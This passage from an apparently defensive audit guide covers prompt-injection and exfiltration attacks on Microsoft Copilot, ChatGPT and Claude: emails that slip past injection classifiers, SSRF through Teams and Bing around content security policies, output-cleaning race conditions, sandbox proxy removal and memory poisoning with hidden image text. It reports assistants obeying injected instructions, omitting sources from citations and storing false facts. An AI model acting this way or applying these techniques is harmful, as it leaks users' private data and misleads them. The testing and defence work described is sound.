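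| Links on fetched pages | Paul, July 2026 | Fixed by 15 July 2026 |

dyb's list of earlier attacks describes Anthropic as having restricted the Files API after Rehberger's report. PromptArmor's demonstration in January contradicts this for the first few months, and neither Anthropic nor Oasis Security confirms a later fix for claude.ai. The two-account test would show whether the route is still open there.

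## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaving through trusted services

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for businesses that answers questions using a company's email, files, calendars and chats. It can read whatever the employee asking the question can read. Outsiders can't open Copilot, but they can email the employee, and Copilot may read that email.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published five findings about Microsoft's Copilot assistants. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected the business product, while Reprompt and CoSnitch used the consumer site. In most of the attacks on the business product, the attacker could get one of Microsoft's own services to request an outside address that contained the data. The attacker therefore didn't need an account with a permitted company to receive the data, unlike in Luz's attack on Claude.

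### EchoLeak: an email that passed three controls

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack by Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security. Aim Security co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it and wrote private data into the address of an image. The browser then requested the image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, so this was a zero-click attack.

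The email first had to reach the model, and Copilot retrieves only the passages that seem relevant to a question. Many such systems represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and choose the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. If Copilot works this way, which Ravia assumed but couldn't confirm, an email on one subject comes up only for questions on that subject. The team therefore wrote a long email with many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each one. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics.

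A tester should ask a similar range of ordinary questions and record both how often Copilot retrieves the test email and how often it then follows the email's instructions. Otherwise, the model could look resistant only because Copilot rarely retrieved the email.

Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection. The email got past the classifier because its instructions were written to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia points out that such an email is hard to distinguish from ordinary work mail. He argues for controls that detect what he calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company makes the model use data from inside it.

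Copilot also removed external links and images from its answers. The filter caught the usual Markdown notation, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed an alternative that puts the address on a separate line. The app could display both, so a tester has to try every notation the app accepts. Microsoft could avoid the mismatch by checking addresses in the code that turns text into links and images.

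The email contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its citations. An auditor therefore can't rely on the citations as a record of what the model read.

### Why a browser rule cannot stop a server

The third control was a content security policy, a set of lists that a website sends to the browser with each page. One list names the hosts from which the browser may load images, and others cover resources such as scripts and fonts. Before requesting an image, the browser checks the host in the image's address against the list. If the host doesn't match any entry, the browser doesn't send the request, so the data in the address doesn't leave the browser that way.

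The browser checks the list again if a permitted server redirects it to another host. A policy that permitted Bing but not Tenable's server would therefore have blocked the Bing tracking links that Tenable used against ChatGPT.

In 2025, Copilot's image list had 29 distinct entries, including SharePoint, Teams and Bing. Ravia's team looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address for them. Making a server send a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). Combined with an injection, it works like this:

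1. Copilot writes an image address on a permitted Microsoft host. This address contains a second one, on the attacker's server, which includes the private data.
2. The browser finds the Microsoft host on its list and sends the request.
3. The Microsoft service reads the second address and requests it.
4. The attacker's server logs the request, along with the data.

The content security policy applies only to step 2, because the browser enforces it and the request in step 3 comes from Microsoft's server. A stricter browser check wouldn't help, because the host it checks is a genuine Microsoft host.

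The team first found a SharePoint service that would fetch the address, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site beforehand. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. In *EchoLeak*, their case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) also identify this Teams proxy as the way around the policy.

Ordinary SSRF tests could miss this leak because they usually check whether an attacker can make a server contact something on its own internal network. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried this kind of attack, attempting to get Perplexity's servers to request credentials from internal cloud services. Perplexity says its checks on outgoing addresses and permissions blocked every probe.

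In EchoLeak, the Teams service contacted an ordinary public website using an address that contained the leaked data. A service that refuses every internal address can still leak data this way. An auditor therefore needs to test whether the service will fetch arbitrary public addresses as well as internal ones.

Microsoft could remove such services from the image list or permit only the folders that contain Copilot's own pictures. If Copilot needs a service that fetches outside images, that service could require proof that the image address came from an approved source. A check that the request came from a Copilot page would not be enough, because the injected image request also comes from one.

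### Reprompt and CoSnitch: attacks that begin with a link

In January 2026, the data security firm Varonis published Reprompt, an attack that could extract data from Microsoft Copilot with a single click. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not at risk. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) covers both Reprompt and ZombieAgent, which Radware disclosed the same month.

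The victim clicked a link that opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt. Copilot's safeguards against data leaks applied only to the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second attempt succeeded. Copilot then kept returning to the attacker's server for new instructions, even after the victim closed the chat. The server could choose each question based on the previous answers, so an investigator who had only the original link could not tell what Copilot had leaked.

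A tester who stopped after the first blocked request would have concluded that this control worked. Testers have to repeat the request in the same conversation and keep the receiving server running after the chat closes.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how Varonis found CoSnitch, which became public in August 2026. Each time Copilot refused a request, its refusal included a reason. The researchers used these reasons to work out its defences and find a link that ran a prompt as soon as the victim opened it. If the victim had connected Gmail, Drive or a calendar, the prompt could reach that data too. CoSnitch also let a web page plant a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory.

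Radware had similarly asked ChatGPT's research agent about its tools while developing ShadowLeak. A model's description of its own controls may be wrong, but it can give a tester ideas to try. In a commissioned audit, the vendor can provide documentation instead, which saves time and lets the tester check the product's controls against it.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. TechRadar found no explanation of the fix and speculated that Microsoft had told Copilot to reveal less about its defences. Such an instruction would make testing harder but might not strengthen the defences.

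### SearchLeak: cleaning an answer after the browser has used it

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) applies the same kind of prompt link to Microsoft 365 Copilot's company search. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image URL. Subject lines can include one-time login codes, which could help an attacker get into other accounts.

To control dangerous output, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block, which makes a browser display an image tag (the HTML that loads a picture) as plain text. However, Copilot applied the wrapper only after it had finished generating the answer.

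The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived, before Copilot wrapped it in the code block. Once the image tag was complete, the browser treated it as a real image and requested it. By the time Copilot finished the answer and wrapped it, the browser had already sent the request. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

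To close the gap, the app has to clean each piece of the answer before the browser receives it. A tag may arrive in two pieces that look harmless separately, so the app also has to hold back an unfinished tag until it can check all of it.

A tester who looked only at the finished answer would have seen a harmless block of code. A better test is to request a long answer with a canary image near the beginning, so the browser has plenty of time to request the image before the cleaning starts. The tester starts recording the browser's requests before running the prompt, then compares them with the receiving server's log.

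The image request still had to satisfy the content security policy, which allowed the browser to contact Bing. Bing has a feature that finds pictures similar to one at a given address, and its server fetches that picture. Bing's server therefore requested an address on Varonis' server that contained the email title.

Bing was already on the image list that Ravia published a year earlier. Checking that list for services that fetch outside addresses might have revealed this route, if the feature already worked that way.

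Varonis says the chain needed all three flaws: the prompt link, the late cleaning and Bing's fetch. Repairing any one would therefore have stopped SearchLeak but left the other two available for a different attack. Varonis doesn't say which flaws Microsoft repaired.

According to The Next Web, Microsoft registered the flaw on 4 June 2026, and customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft called it critical but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. An audit report should therefore describe what an attacker could obtain as well as give a score.

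### ReLeak: images fetched by Bing

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato AI Labs, the team that had found EchoLeak, found these attacks too. The team joined the security company Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security.

All three attacks began with an email that Copilot retrieved during an ordinary task. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato as saying that Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed one "presented as a routine business requirement". The team used AI agents to write test prompts, analyse Copilot's refusals and revise the prompts in response, which made the attack adaptive.

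In the first attack, Copilot put confidential text in an image's address, the browser contacted Bing, and Bing passed the text to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this attack with SearchLeak, which used a similar route but needed the victim to click a link. TechRadar says Teams fetched the image, but Antipov, Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* say Bing did.

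An auditor testing a repair should therefore start the request from an email as well as from a prompt link. If Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak only by changing how the search page handled links, a test with the original link would pass, but an email could still cause data to leave through Bing.

### ReLeak: documents that leak after the chat

In the second attack, Copilot created a document containing a web address with private data in it and saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. A background service then processed the document and requested the address. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

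Antipov reports that in Cato's tests, the request arrived one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. Cleaning Copilot's answer or restricting the browser could not have stopped the request, because the address was in a file and Microsoft's servers made the request.

A security service that inspects links can cause the same leak. If it requests the full address to check whether the site is dangerous, it sends the site any data the address contains. Checking the domain's reputation without contacting the site would avoid this.

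To test background processing, an auditor asks Copilot to create one file of each type, with a different canary address in each, and then closes the chat without opening the files. The server should keep recording requests well beyond eight minutes, since other services may process the files later. Opening each file in a second trial would show whether previews or the Office apps also make requests. The auditor uses new canary addresses for each trial to tell which action caused each request.

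### ReLeak: a network limit that code could remove

Copilot's code interpreter runs Python in a sandbox. Antipov reports that Microsoft's documentation describes this sandbox as allowing no network traffic in or out. But Cato got the code to send private data directly to an outside server.

According to TechRadar, the sandbox directed traffic through a proxy using environment variables, which are settings that programs can read when they start. The injected instructions made Copilot remove those settings, which let the code connect directly.

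Settings like these work only if the program follows them. To enforce the limit, the network outside the sandbox has to block every connection that doesn't go through the proxy. Code inside the sandbox then can't get around the limit by changing its own settings.

A tester can run code that clears the proxy settings and tries to reach the tester's own server, first by name and then by IP address. The tester should also log DNS lookups, since Check Point used them to get data out of ChatGPT's code environment. If Microsoft promises no outside traffic, any request or lookup that reaches the server breaks that promise.

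The same interpreter is available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. According to Antipov, nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those products, so an audit should test them separately.

### Listing every service that fetches an address

Each attack on the business Copilot, except the one through the code interpreter, relied on a service that fetched an address that appeared in the assistant's output. An auditor should list every place where the assistant can put an address and all the software that later processes it, including services outside the assistant.

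| Where the address appears | What may request it | When to watch the server |
|---|---|---|
| An image in an answer | The browser, or a permitted service such as Bing | From the first word of the answer |
| A generated document | A storage service, a preview or an Office app | After the chat closes, and again when someone opens the file |
| A message to another person | The messaging app's preview service | Before anyone opens the message |
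| Code that the assistant runs | The sandbox itself | While the code runs |

An outside tester can start with the content security policy, which any visitor can read, and check each host it allows for functions that accept an address. The policy doesn't list background services, so the tester also has to create files and messages and wait for requests. The vendor's staff can search the code and outgoing network logs, which should give a more complete list.

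Link previews create the same problem in products that send messages. In the leaks that Willison and PromptArmor described, the messaging app fetched an address the assistant had posted, even though no one had clicked it.

A content security policy on the assistant's page can't stop a link preview, because the message appears in a different app and the request may come from that app's server. If the app doesn't let the assistant's developer turn previews off, the developer has to check every address before the assistant posts it. This includes addresses in plain text, because many apps automatically turn them into links.

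To test previews, the auditor asks the assistant to post a canary address in a private channel with no other members. If a request arrives before the auditor opens the channel, a server probably generated the preview. If it arrives only when the auditor opens the channel, the app on the auditor's device may have sent it. The auditor should repeat the test for each messaging app, since turning off previews in Slack has no effect in Telegram.

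### Cato's charge of too little progress

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The fixes provide some evidence on both sides.

| Finding | Input channel | Control that failed | Outbound route | CVE number | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Injection classifier, link removal and content security policy | Image fetched by Teams | CVE-2025-32711 | By June 2025 |
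| Reprompt | Prompt link | Leak safeguard on repeated requests | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server | None given | By January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Prompt link | Output cleaning and content security policy | Image fetched by Bing | CVE-2026-42824 | By 15 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Prompt link and web page | Guardrails on prompts and memory | Transfer to the attacker's server, method not specified | CVE-2026-24301 | Mid-August 2026 |
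| ReLeak, images | Email | Injection classifier and content security policy | Image fetched by Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Email | Injection classifier | Background file processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Injection classifier and sandbox network limit | Direct connection from the sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

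(CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws.)

Microsoft became faster at fixing the flaws this team reported, though not in every case. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, according to Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Microsoft had released a fix by June. Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them all within 16 weeks. CoSnitch took about eight months to fix.

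Cato has a stronger case on the design. The team got past the injection classifier in both 2025 and 2026 by making instructions look like ordinary work. Bing could still be used to send data out at least six weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak, which suggests that Microsoft had stopped one attack without restricting Bing's ability to fetch addresses in general. Ravia's team had already encountered and bypassed the content security policy that TechRadar presents as a change made after EchoLeak, so the policy doesn't count as progress since then.

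Copilot also gained new features between the two reports, so some of the ReLeak routes may come from those features rather than from a failure to fix old flaws. This explanation seems more plausible for generated documents or code execution than for Bing, which Copilot's policy already permitted in 2025.

Infosecurity Magazine includes no reply from Microsoft to Cato's criticism. In its EchoLeak advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an outsider obtain information. It also confirmed to Ravia's team that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato knew of none affected by ReLeak. The absence of known victims is reassuring, but the researchers did get past the controls.

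Microsoft publicly rated the interpreter flaw 8.6 out of 10, up from an earlier score of 7.4. The public records for the other two ReLeak flaws still had no details when Cato published its report, so it was harder for outsiders to check Cato's account against Microsoft's.

Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's built-in defences. Its criticism of the outbound routes still seems justified, because Varonis independently found the Bing route. There is less evidence on whether Copilot itself became better at resisting injections. Cato reports that Copilot refused direct instructions in 2026, but neither Ravia's report nor the coverage of ReLeak gives an attack success rate to compare.

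## Testing what an assistant will write to its memory

Several of the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot planted entries in the assistant's memory. Tenable did this through ChatGPT's browsing model, Radware through a shared file, and Varonis through a web page that Copilot opened. Memory needs its own test because a planted entry can mislead the user for months, even if no data leaves the product.

In 2024, Johann Rehberger demonstrated SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. OpenAI's fix stopped only the data leak, and a web page could still plant memories, so a retest that looked only for the leak would have passed the app. According to Embrace The Red, the original injection stopped working in July 2024, before the fix, but Rehberger found another that worked.

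### Four stages and the evidence for each

A planted memory causes harm if outside content triggers a memory write, the user doesn't notice and remove the memory, the product retrieves it later, and it changes what the assistant says or does. A product can fail at one of these stages and still stop the attack at the next, so a tester needs separate evidence for each.

| Stage | Question | Evidence |
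|---|---|---|
| Write | Does outside content cause a memory write? | The stored entries before and after the assistant reads the test content, and the same comparison for a copy without the injection |
| Visibility | Does the user see it? | A screen recording of the whole exchange, and the entry as the settings page displays it |
| Retrieval | Does the entry reach the model later? | A canary fact that appears in a new chat, or the vendor's log of the model's context |
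| Action | Does it change anything? | The same request on two accounts, one with the entry and one without, and a record of every tool call |

Products often reword what they store, so the tester has to compare meanings as well as exact strings. A copy of the document without the injection serves as a control, because an assistant may save facts from a harmless document too.

If the canary fact doesn't appear in an answer, the product may not have retrieved it, or the model may have received it and ignored it. An auditor needs a log of the model's context to tell which happened.

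For the last stage, a tool call is better evidence than the assistant's account of what it did. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' memory, counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls an outbound tool with the attacker's address among the inputs.

Testers also have to keep observing the assistant after it writes to memory, because an attack may not take effect immediately. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only when triggered. Checking one step at a time could miss both kinds until the effects appeared in later interactions.

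### Claude Opus 4.7 and a picture puzzle

In April 2026 Rehberger tested whether a picture could get Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, to save false facts to its memory. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes how he had ChatGPT draw a puzzle whose solution was a statement about the user. The picture also contained dark text on a black background, which a person would easily overlook. He gave Claude the picture and asked only for an analysis.

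Claude solved the puzzle and called its memory tool five times, once to view the existing entries and four times to add new ones. It recorded that the user was Neo, a 43-year-old NASA astronaut who liked ice cream and cookies. Claude would then receive these details in later conversations. Claude stored false details in five of Rehberger's ten runs, which give only a rough idea of the true rate.

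Rehberger opened a separate paid account for this test because Claude's answers drew on the user's history, and his main account was full of conversations about prompt injection. Those conversations might have made Claude warier than it would be with an ordinary user, or more willing to treat an attack as research. Either effect would have made the result a poor guide to how Claude behaves on other people's accounts.

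A fact left over from one run could prevent a write in the next, because the instructions for Claude's memory tool tell the model to check for duplicates before adding an entry. The tester should delete the stored facts and old chats before each run, or use a new account. Rehberger doesn't say whether he did this. A second series of tests on an account with an invented but ordinary history would also be useful, since most real users have a history and a false fact may contradict something in it.

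In every run, Claude either identified a possible prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the facts, but nothing in the product acted on these suspicions. Whenever Claude called the memory tool, the tool stored the entry. A tester who graded the transcripts might have recorded ten successes for Claude, while the memory settings would have shown five failures. To turn the suspicions into a control, Anthropic would need software that blocks the tool when Claude or a separate classifier flags a problem.

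Rehberger adds that versions of Opus that reason before answering are more susceptible to injection than versions that don't, both in his own tests and in Anthropic's published results. The audit should therefore test the assistant with reasoning on and off if the product offers both.

### Why false facts pass a rule against commands

Anthropic's instructions for the memory tool forbid Claude from storing commands verbatim, for example an order to fetch a dangerous site on every message. Rehberger wondered whether Anthropic had added the rule in response to attacks like SpAIware, which depended on a stored command like this. He found instructions harder to plant than facts in reasoning models such as Opus.

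The statement "User works as an astronaut at NASA" passes all three of the tool's rules. It is not a command, it contains no password or similar secret, and it passes the required check for conflicts because an empty account has nothing to contradict.

These facts were harmless, but others could do as much damage as a command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email that claims a colleague has a new address, which the assistant saves. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. A command can also be reworded as a fact, for instance as a claim that the user prefers to skip a security check.

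The same instructions strongly push Claude to save things. They tell it that acknowledging a request to remember something without using the tool amounts to lying to the user. They tell it to check with the user before removing or replacing an entry, but contain no such step for adding one.

Rehberger had reported the problem through HackerOne in March, apparently based on earlier demonstrations against Opus 4.6. HackerOne closed the report as a safety issue, as OpenAI had done with his 2024 report, and suggested an address at Anthropic, but Anthropic never replied. He mentions no fix. Anthropic has since changed how Claude's memory works, so the 2026 result may not apply to the current product.

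### What larger experiments found

Three studies from 2026 ran many more trials than one person could run by hand. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues) paired documents from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles and legal filings, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 were meant to change how an agent used its tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues) ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Torres and colleagues sent 16 false emails and calendar invitations, five times each, to five research agents that had already processed a simulated working week.

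| Experiment | Models | Successful writes | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, preferences and beliefs | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 to 99.8 percent | 42 to 85 percent of related chats, once retrieved |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, tool use | The same six | 6.5 to 97.0 percent | 60 to 89 percent of related tasks, once retrieved |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.25 percent | 17.40 percent, after a successful write |
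| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.67 percent | 64.70 percent, after a successful write |
| Torres and colleagues | Four, including GPT-5.4-mini | About 98 percent | About 60 percent |

The studies define a later effect differently, so the results in the last column can't be compared across studies. The write rates in the first two rows are for assistants in which the model itself calls the memory tool, as Claude did in Rehberger's test.

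OpenClaw and Hermes ran the same model, so the difference between them must come from the surrounding software. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. An audit of a model's memory behaviour in one product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another. Torres and colleagues' agents mostly keep whatever they receive, so the attacker hardly had to persuade them of anything, which explains the 98 percent.

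The wording of the injection mattered as much as it had with Comet. Pulipaka and colleagues first tried a false memory disguised as a user review, which GPT-5.4 stored in 3.0 percent of trials. They then used one model to write injections and a second to explain why each had failed. The best resulting template succeeded in 99.4 percent of trials.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5 percent of the false memories about tool use, by far the lowest rate. But when the researchers placed such memories directly in its context, it acted on them in 60 percent of related tasks. Its safety in this experiment came almost entirely from not storing false memories, so a memory written through some other channel would have bypassed that protection.

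The subject of the later question made the largest difference. A program that selected memories for the model retrieved a false preference in at least 90 percent of related conversations but in no more than 8 percent of unrelated ones. A tester who plants a false fact about travel and then asks about cooking will probably see no effect, unless the product puts every memory into every chat.

An attack has to pass every stage, so its overall success rate is lower than its rate at any single stage. Pulipaka and colleagues reported overall rates of 41.0 to 73.9 percent for related conversations and 3.0 to 66.0 percent for related agent tasks, depending on the model.

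They also tried attacks on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the simulation, so the figures show that the results transfer to real products but are not success rates for a new attack. Neither Pulipaka's measures nor Dash's include a stage for what the user sees, which an auditor of a finished product can easily record.

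MINJA, a 2025 attack, has less bearing on personal assistants because its attacker talks to the agent directly, which only the owner can do on a personal assistant. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA planted records in over 95 percent of attempts and achieved its goal in over 70 percent, on three models. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) adds that the tests largely took place in idealised or controlled settings.

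### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to write to the memory of their visitors' assistants. Microsoft (2026) described website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, including one that sold security products. Free tools generate the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a website into AI memory.

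These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation, or whether any later answer changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. On the other hand, a count based on email misses anyone who saw such a button only on a web page.

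A tester can reproduce the method with an invented company. They put a similar prompt in a link, open the link from another site, and check whether the assistant submits the prompt and stores the recommendation. In a new chat, they ask for suppliers in the same trade and compare the answer with one from an account that never opened the link.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that memory poisoning is not yet in broad use and that researchers are still the main people demonstrating it. Microsoft's evidence partly supports him, since every case it found involved a real business and none involved hackers or scammers.

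But criminal use would be hard to detect. Kasabji himself points out that such an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security software to find, and that the harm may come weeks after the user read the page, so the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. His claim seems reasonable for theft and fraud, but not for advertising, because dozens of companies have already tried to advertise this way.

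### Asking the user before a write

The simplest control that doesn't depend on the model is a confirmation step, where the product shows the user the proposed entry and stores it only if they approve. This would have stopped Rehberger's false memory that the user was an astronaut, since no user would approve a job they don't have. *PerMIT* builds such a step into an agent's memory. To test a confirmation step, the auditor gives the assistant a document that triggers a write, approves nothing, and later checks whether the entry was stored. Background summaries need the same check, because they may store facts without confirmation.

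Users can approve a false entry by mistake, especially an ordinary one such as a colleague's new address. If the product asks them to approve every small fact, they may stop reading the requests. TechRadar describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to ask users mainly when a new entry conflicts with an existing one, and to treat payment details and security contacts as higher risks.

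*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) has the user authorise the particular action instead. The user is then more likely to notice a problem, because a request to send a contract to an unknown address looks stranger than a stored change of address. This approach does not protect against a biased recommendation, which involves no action to approve.

A rule in the system prompt is a weaker substitute. Pulipaka and colleagues told six models not to form memories from outside content. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false preferences and beliefs, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8 percent. An automatically refined version of the rule cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2 percent, but the rate rose to 64.6 percent when the researchers let the attack adapt to the new rule.

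### Recording where a memory came from

If each memory entry has a recorded source, the product can show that source to the user or stop the agent from acting on facts that came from a stranger's page. The record is hard to keep accurate because many agents rewrite what they have read into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a web page that recommends a workflow. The agent stores it as the user's own workflow, so a later action appears to have the user's support.

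The software itself has to attach a source to each note and carry it through every summary. If a note draws on both the user and a web page, it should keep the lower of the two trust levels. To test this, an auditor puts a canary fact on a web page, has the assistant summarise the page, waits for any background process to run, and checks the source recorded for the final entry.

Pre-filled prompts arrive as the user's message, so the record would list the user as the source of a company's advertisement. The product needs to record that the prompt came from a link.

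*MemLineage* (2026) restricts sensitive tools, such as payments and outbound requests, and adds cryptographic signatures that show who wrote an entry but not whether its content is true. Strangers' emails often contain correct information, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that *MemLineage* never lets an agent act on it. That paper would allow this once two independent trusted sources agree, such as a company register and a bank, but would not count two copies of one web page. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that heavy penalties for untrusted sources can exclude legitimate evidence.

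### Separating facts from instructions

A product could store facts but refuse instructions, as Anthropic's rule tries to do. Torres and colleagues propose a more detailed version, called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate memory for its type *t* (how much it resembles an instruction) and its origin *o* (how well known and trusted the sender is). The software then calculates a vulnerability score

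*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and rejects the memory if *V* is 0.6 or more. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, which gives these results.

| Content of the untrusted email | *t* | *V* | Result of this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 1.0 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| A workflow | 0.7 | 0.56 | Passes |
| A contact detail | 0.1 | 0.08 | Passes |
| A fact | 0.0 | 0.00 | Passes |

A false address for a colleague, the researchers' own example of an attack, passes easily. A second check weighs how useful and reliable the information seems, but a memory with a reliability score of zero still passes if the model rates it essential. The strictest level also checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour. This could catch the address, but that judgement also comes from a model reading the attacker's text. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces successful attacks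 with little loss of usefulness.

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84.44 percent of attacks that contained telltale signs such as commands, but only 42.50 percent of those disguised as ordinary facts, past experience or procedures. A cautious policy on what to save may stop more of these disguised attacks. OpenClaw, which saves little, stored 8.33 percent of the plausible false facts, while Hermes stored 64.50 percent.

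An auditor should plant the same false information twice, once as an instruction and once as a plain statement. If the product blocks only the instruction, it is filtering commands and has no defence against false facts.

### Expiry, review and deletion

Expiry limits how long a planted memory can do harm. Kasabji recommends it for entries from unverified sources, along with regular review. The period has to be short to make much difference. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) reports that memories planted by email still worked after 100 or more ordinary sessions. Someone who starts ten chats a day reaches 100 in ten days, so a 30-day limit would leave the attacker plenty of time. Expiry also removes true facts that the user wanted to keep. A tester should check whether a background summary copies the entry and gives it a new date, since the copy could then remain after the original expires.

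Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but TechRadar notes that many never open the settings. Reviewing them works well for spotting a conspicuous entry such as the NASA job, but poorly for a plausible one, unless the product also shows where the entry came from.

To test deletion, the auditor deletes a planted fact from memory, waits until the product has updated any summary, and asks about the subject in a new chat. If the fact reappears, the auditor repeats the test after also deleting the original conversation. This shows whether the product kept a second copy in memory or picked the fact up again from the old chat.

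## Browsers built into coding assistants

Coding assistants work directly on a developer's computer, where they read files, write programs and run commands. That computer also holds passwords, private keys and unreleased code. Many coding assistants now include a small browser, which they use to preview the web app they are building or to read documentation. On 29 October 2026 the security firm Forever Security published tests of the browsers inside five products: the code editors Cursor and VS Code, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Desktop, and GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

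### Three rules from ordinary browsers

An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that follow from this:

- a page cannot run commands on the computer
- a local file cannot read the user's other files
- only the browser writes the address bar

The vendors had loosened restrictions in their built-in browsers so that the assistant could preview a local project or read an open tab. Forever's researchers, led by Gal Weizman, checked whether these changes had broken any of the three rules and found one broken rule in each product.

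| Product | Rule that failed | Vendor's response | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | No reply to the report of 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | GitHub fixed the flaw before Forever reported it | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Codex | A local file cannot read other files | No reply to the report of 27 July, but OpenAI told the press it was working on a fix | Not fixed |
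| VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | Microsoft declined the report of 10 September | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | Anthropic declined the report of 23 July but accepted one that another team filed a day later | Not stated |

The status column follows Cornelißen's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026). Cornelißen also checked that week's release notes for VS Code and Codex and found no matching fix. He points out that Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but he considers the technical details well documented.

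The rules of ordinary browsers make good audit criteria because the auditor can open the same test page in Chrome and in the assistant's browser and compare the results. If Chrome blocks something that the assistant's browser allows, the vendor has to explain why. Many of these tests also don't depend on the model, so they need fewer repeats than injection tests.

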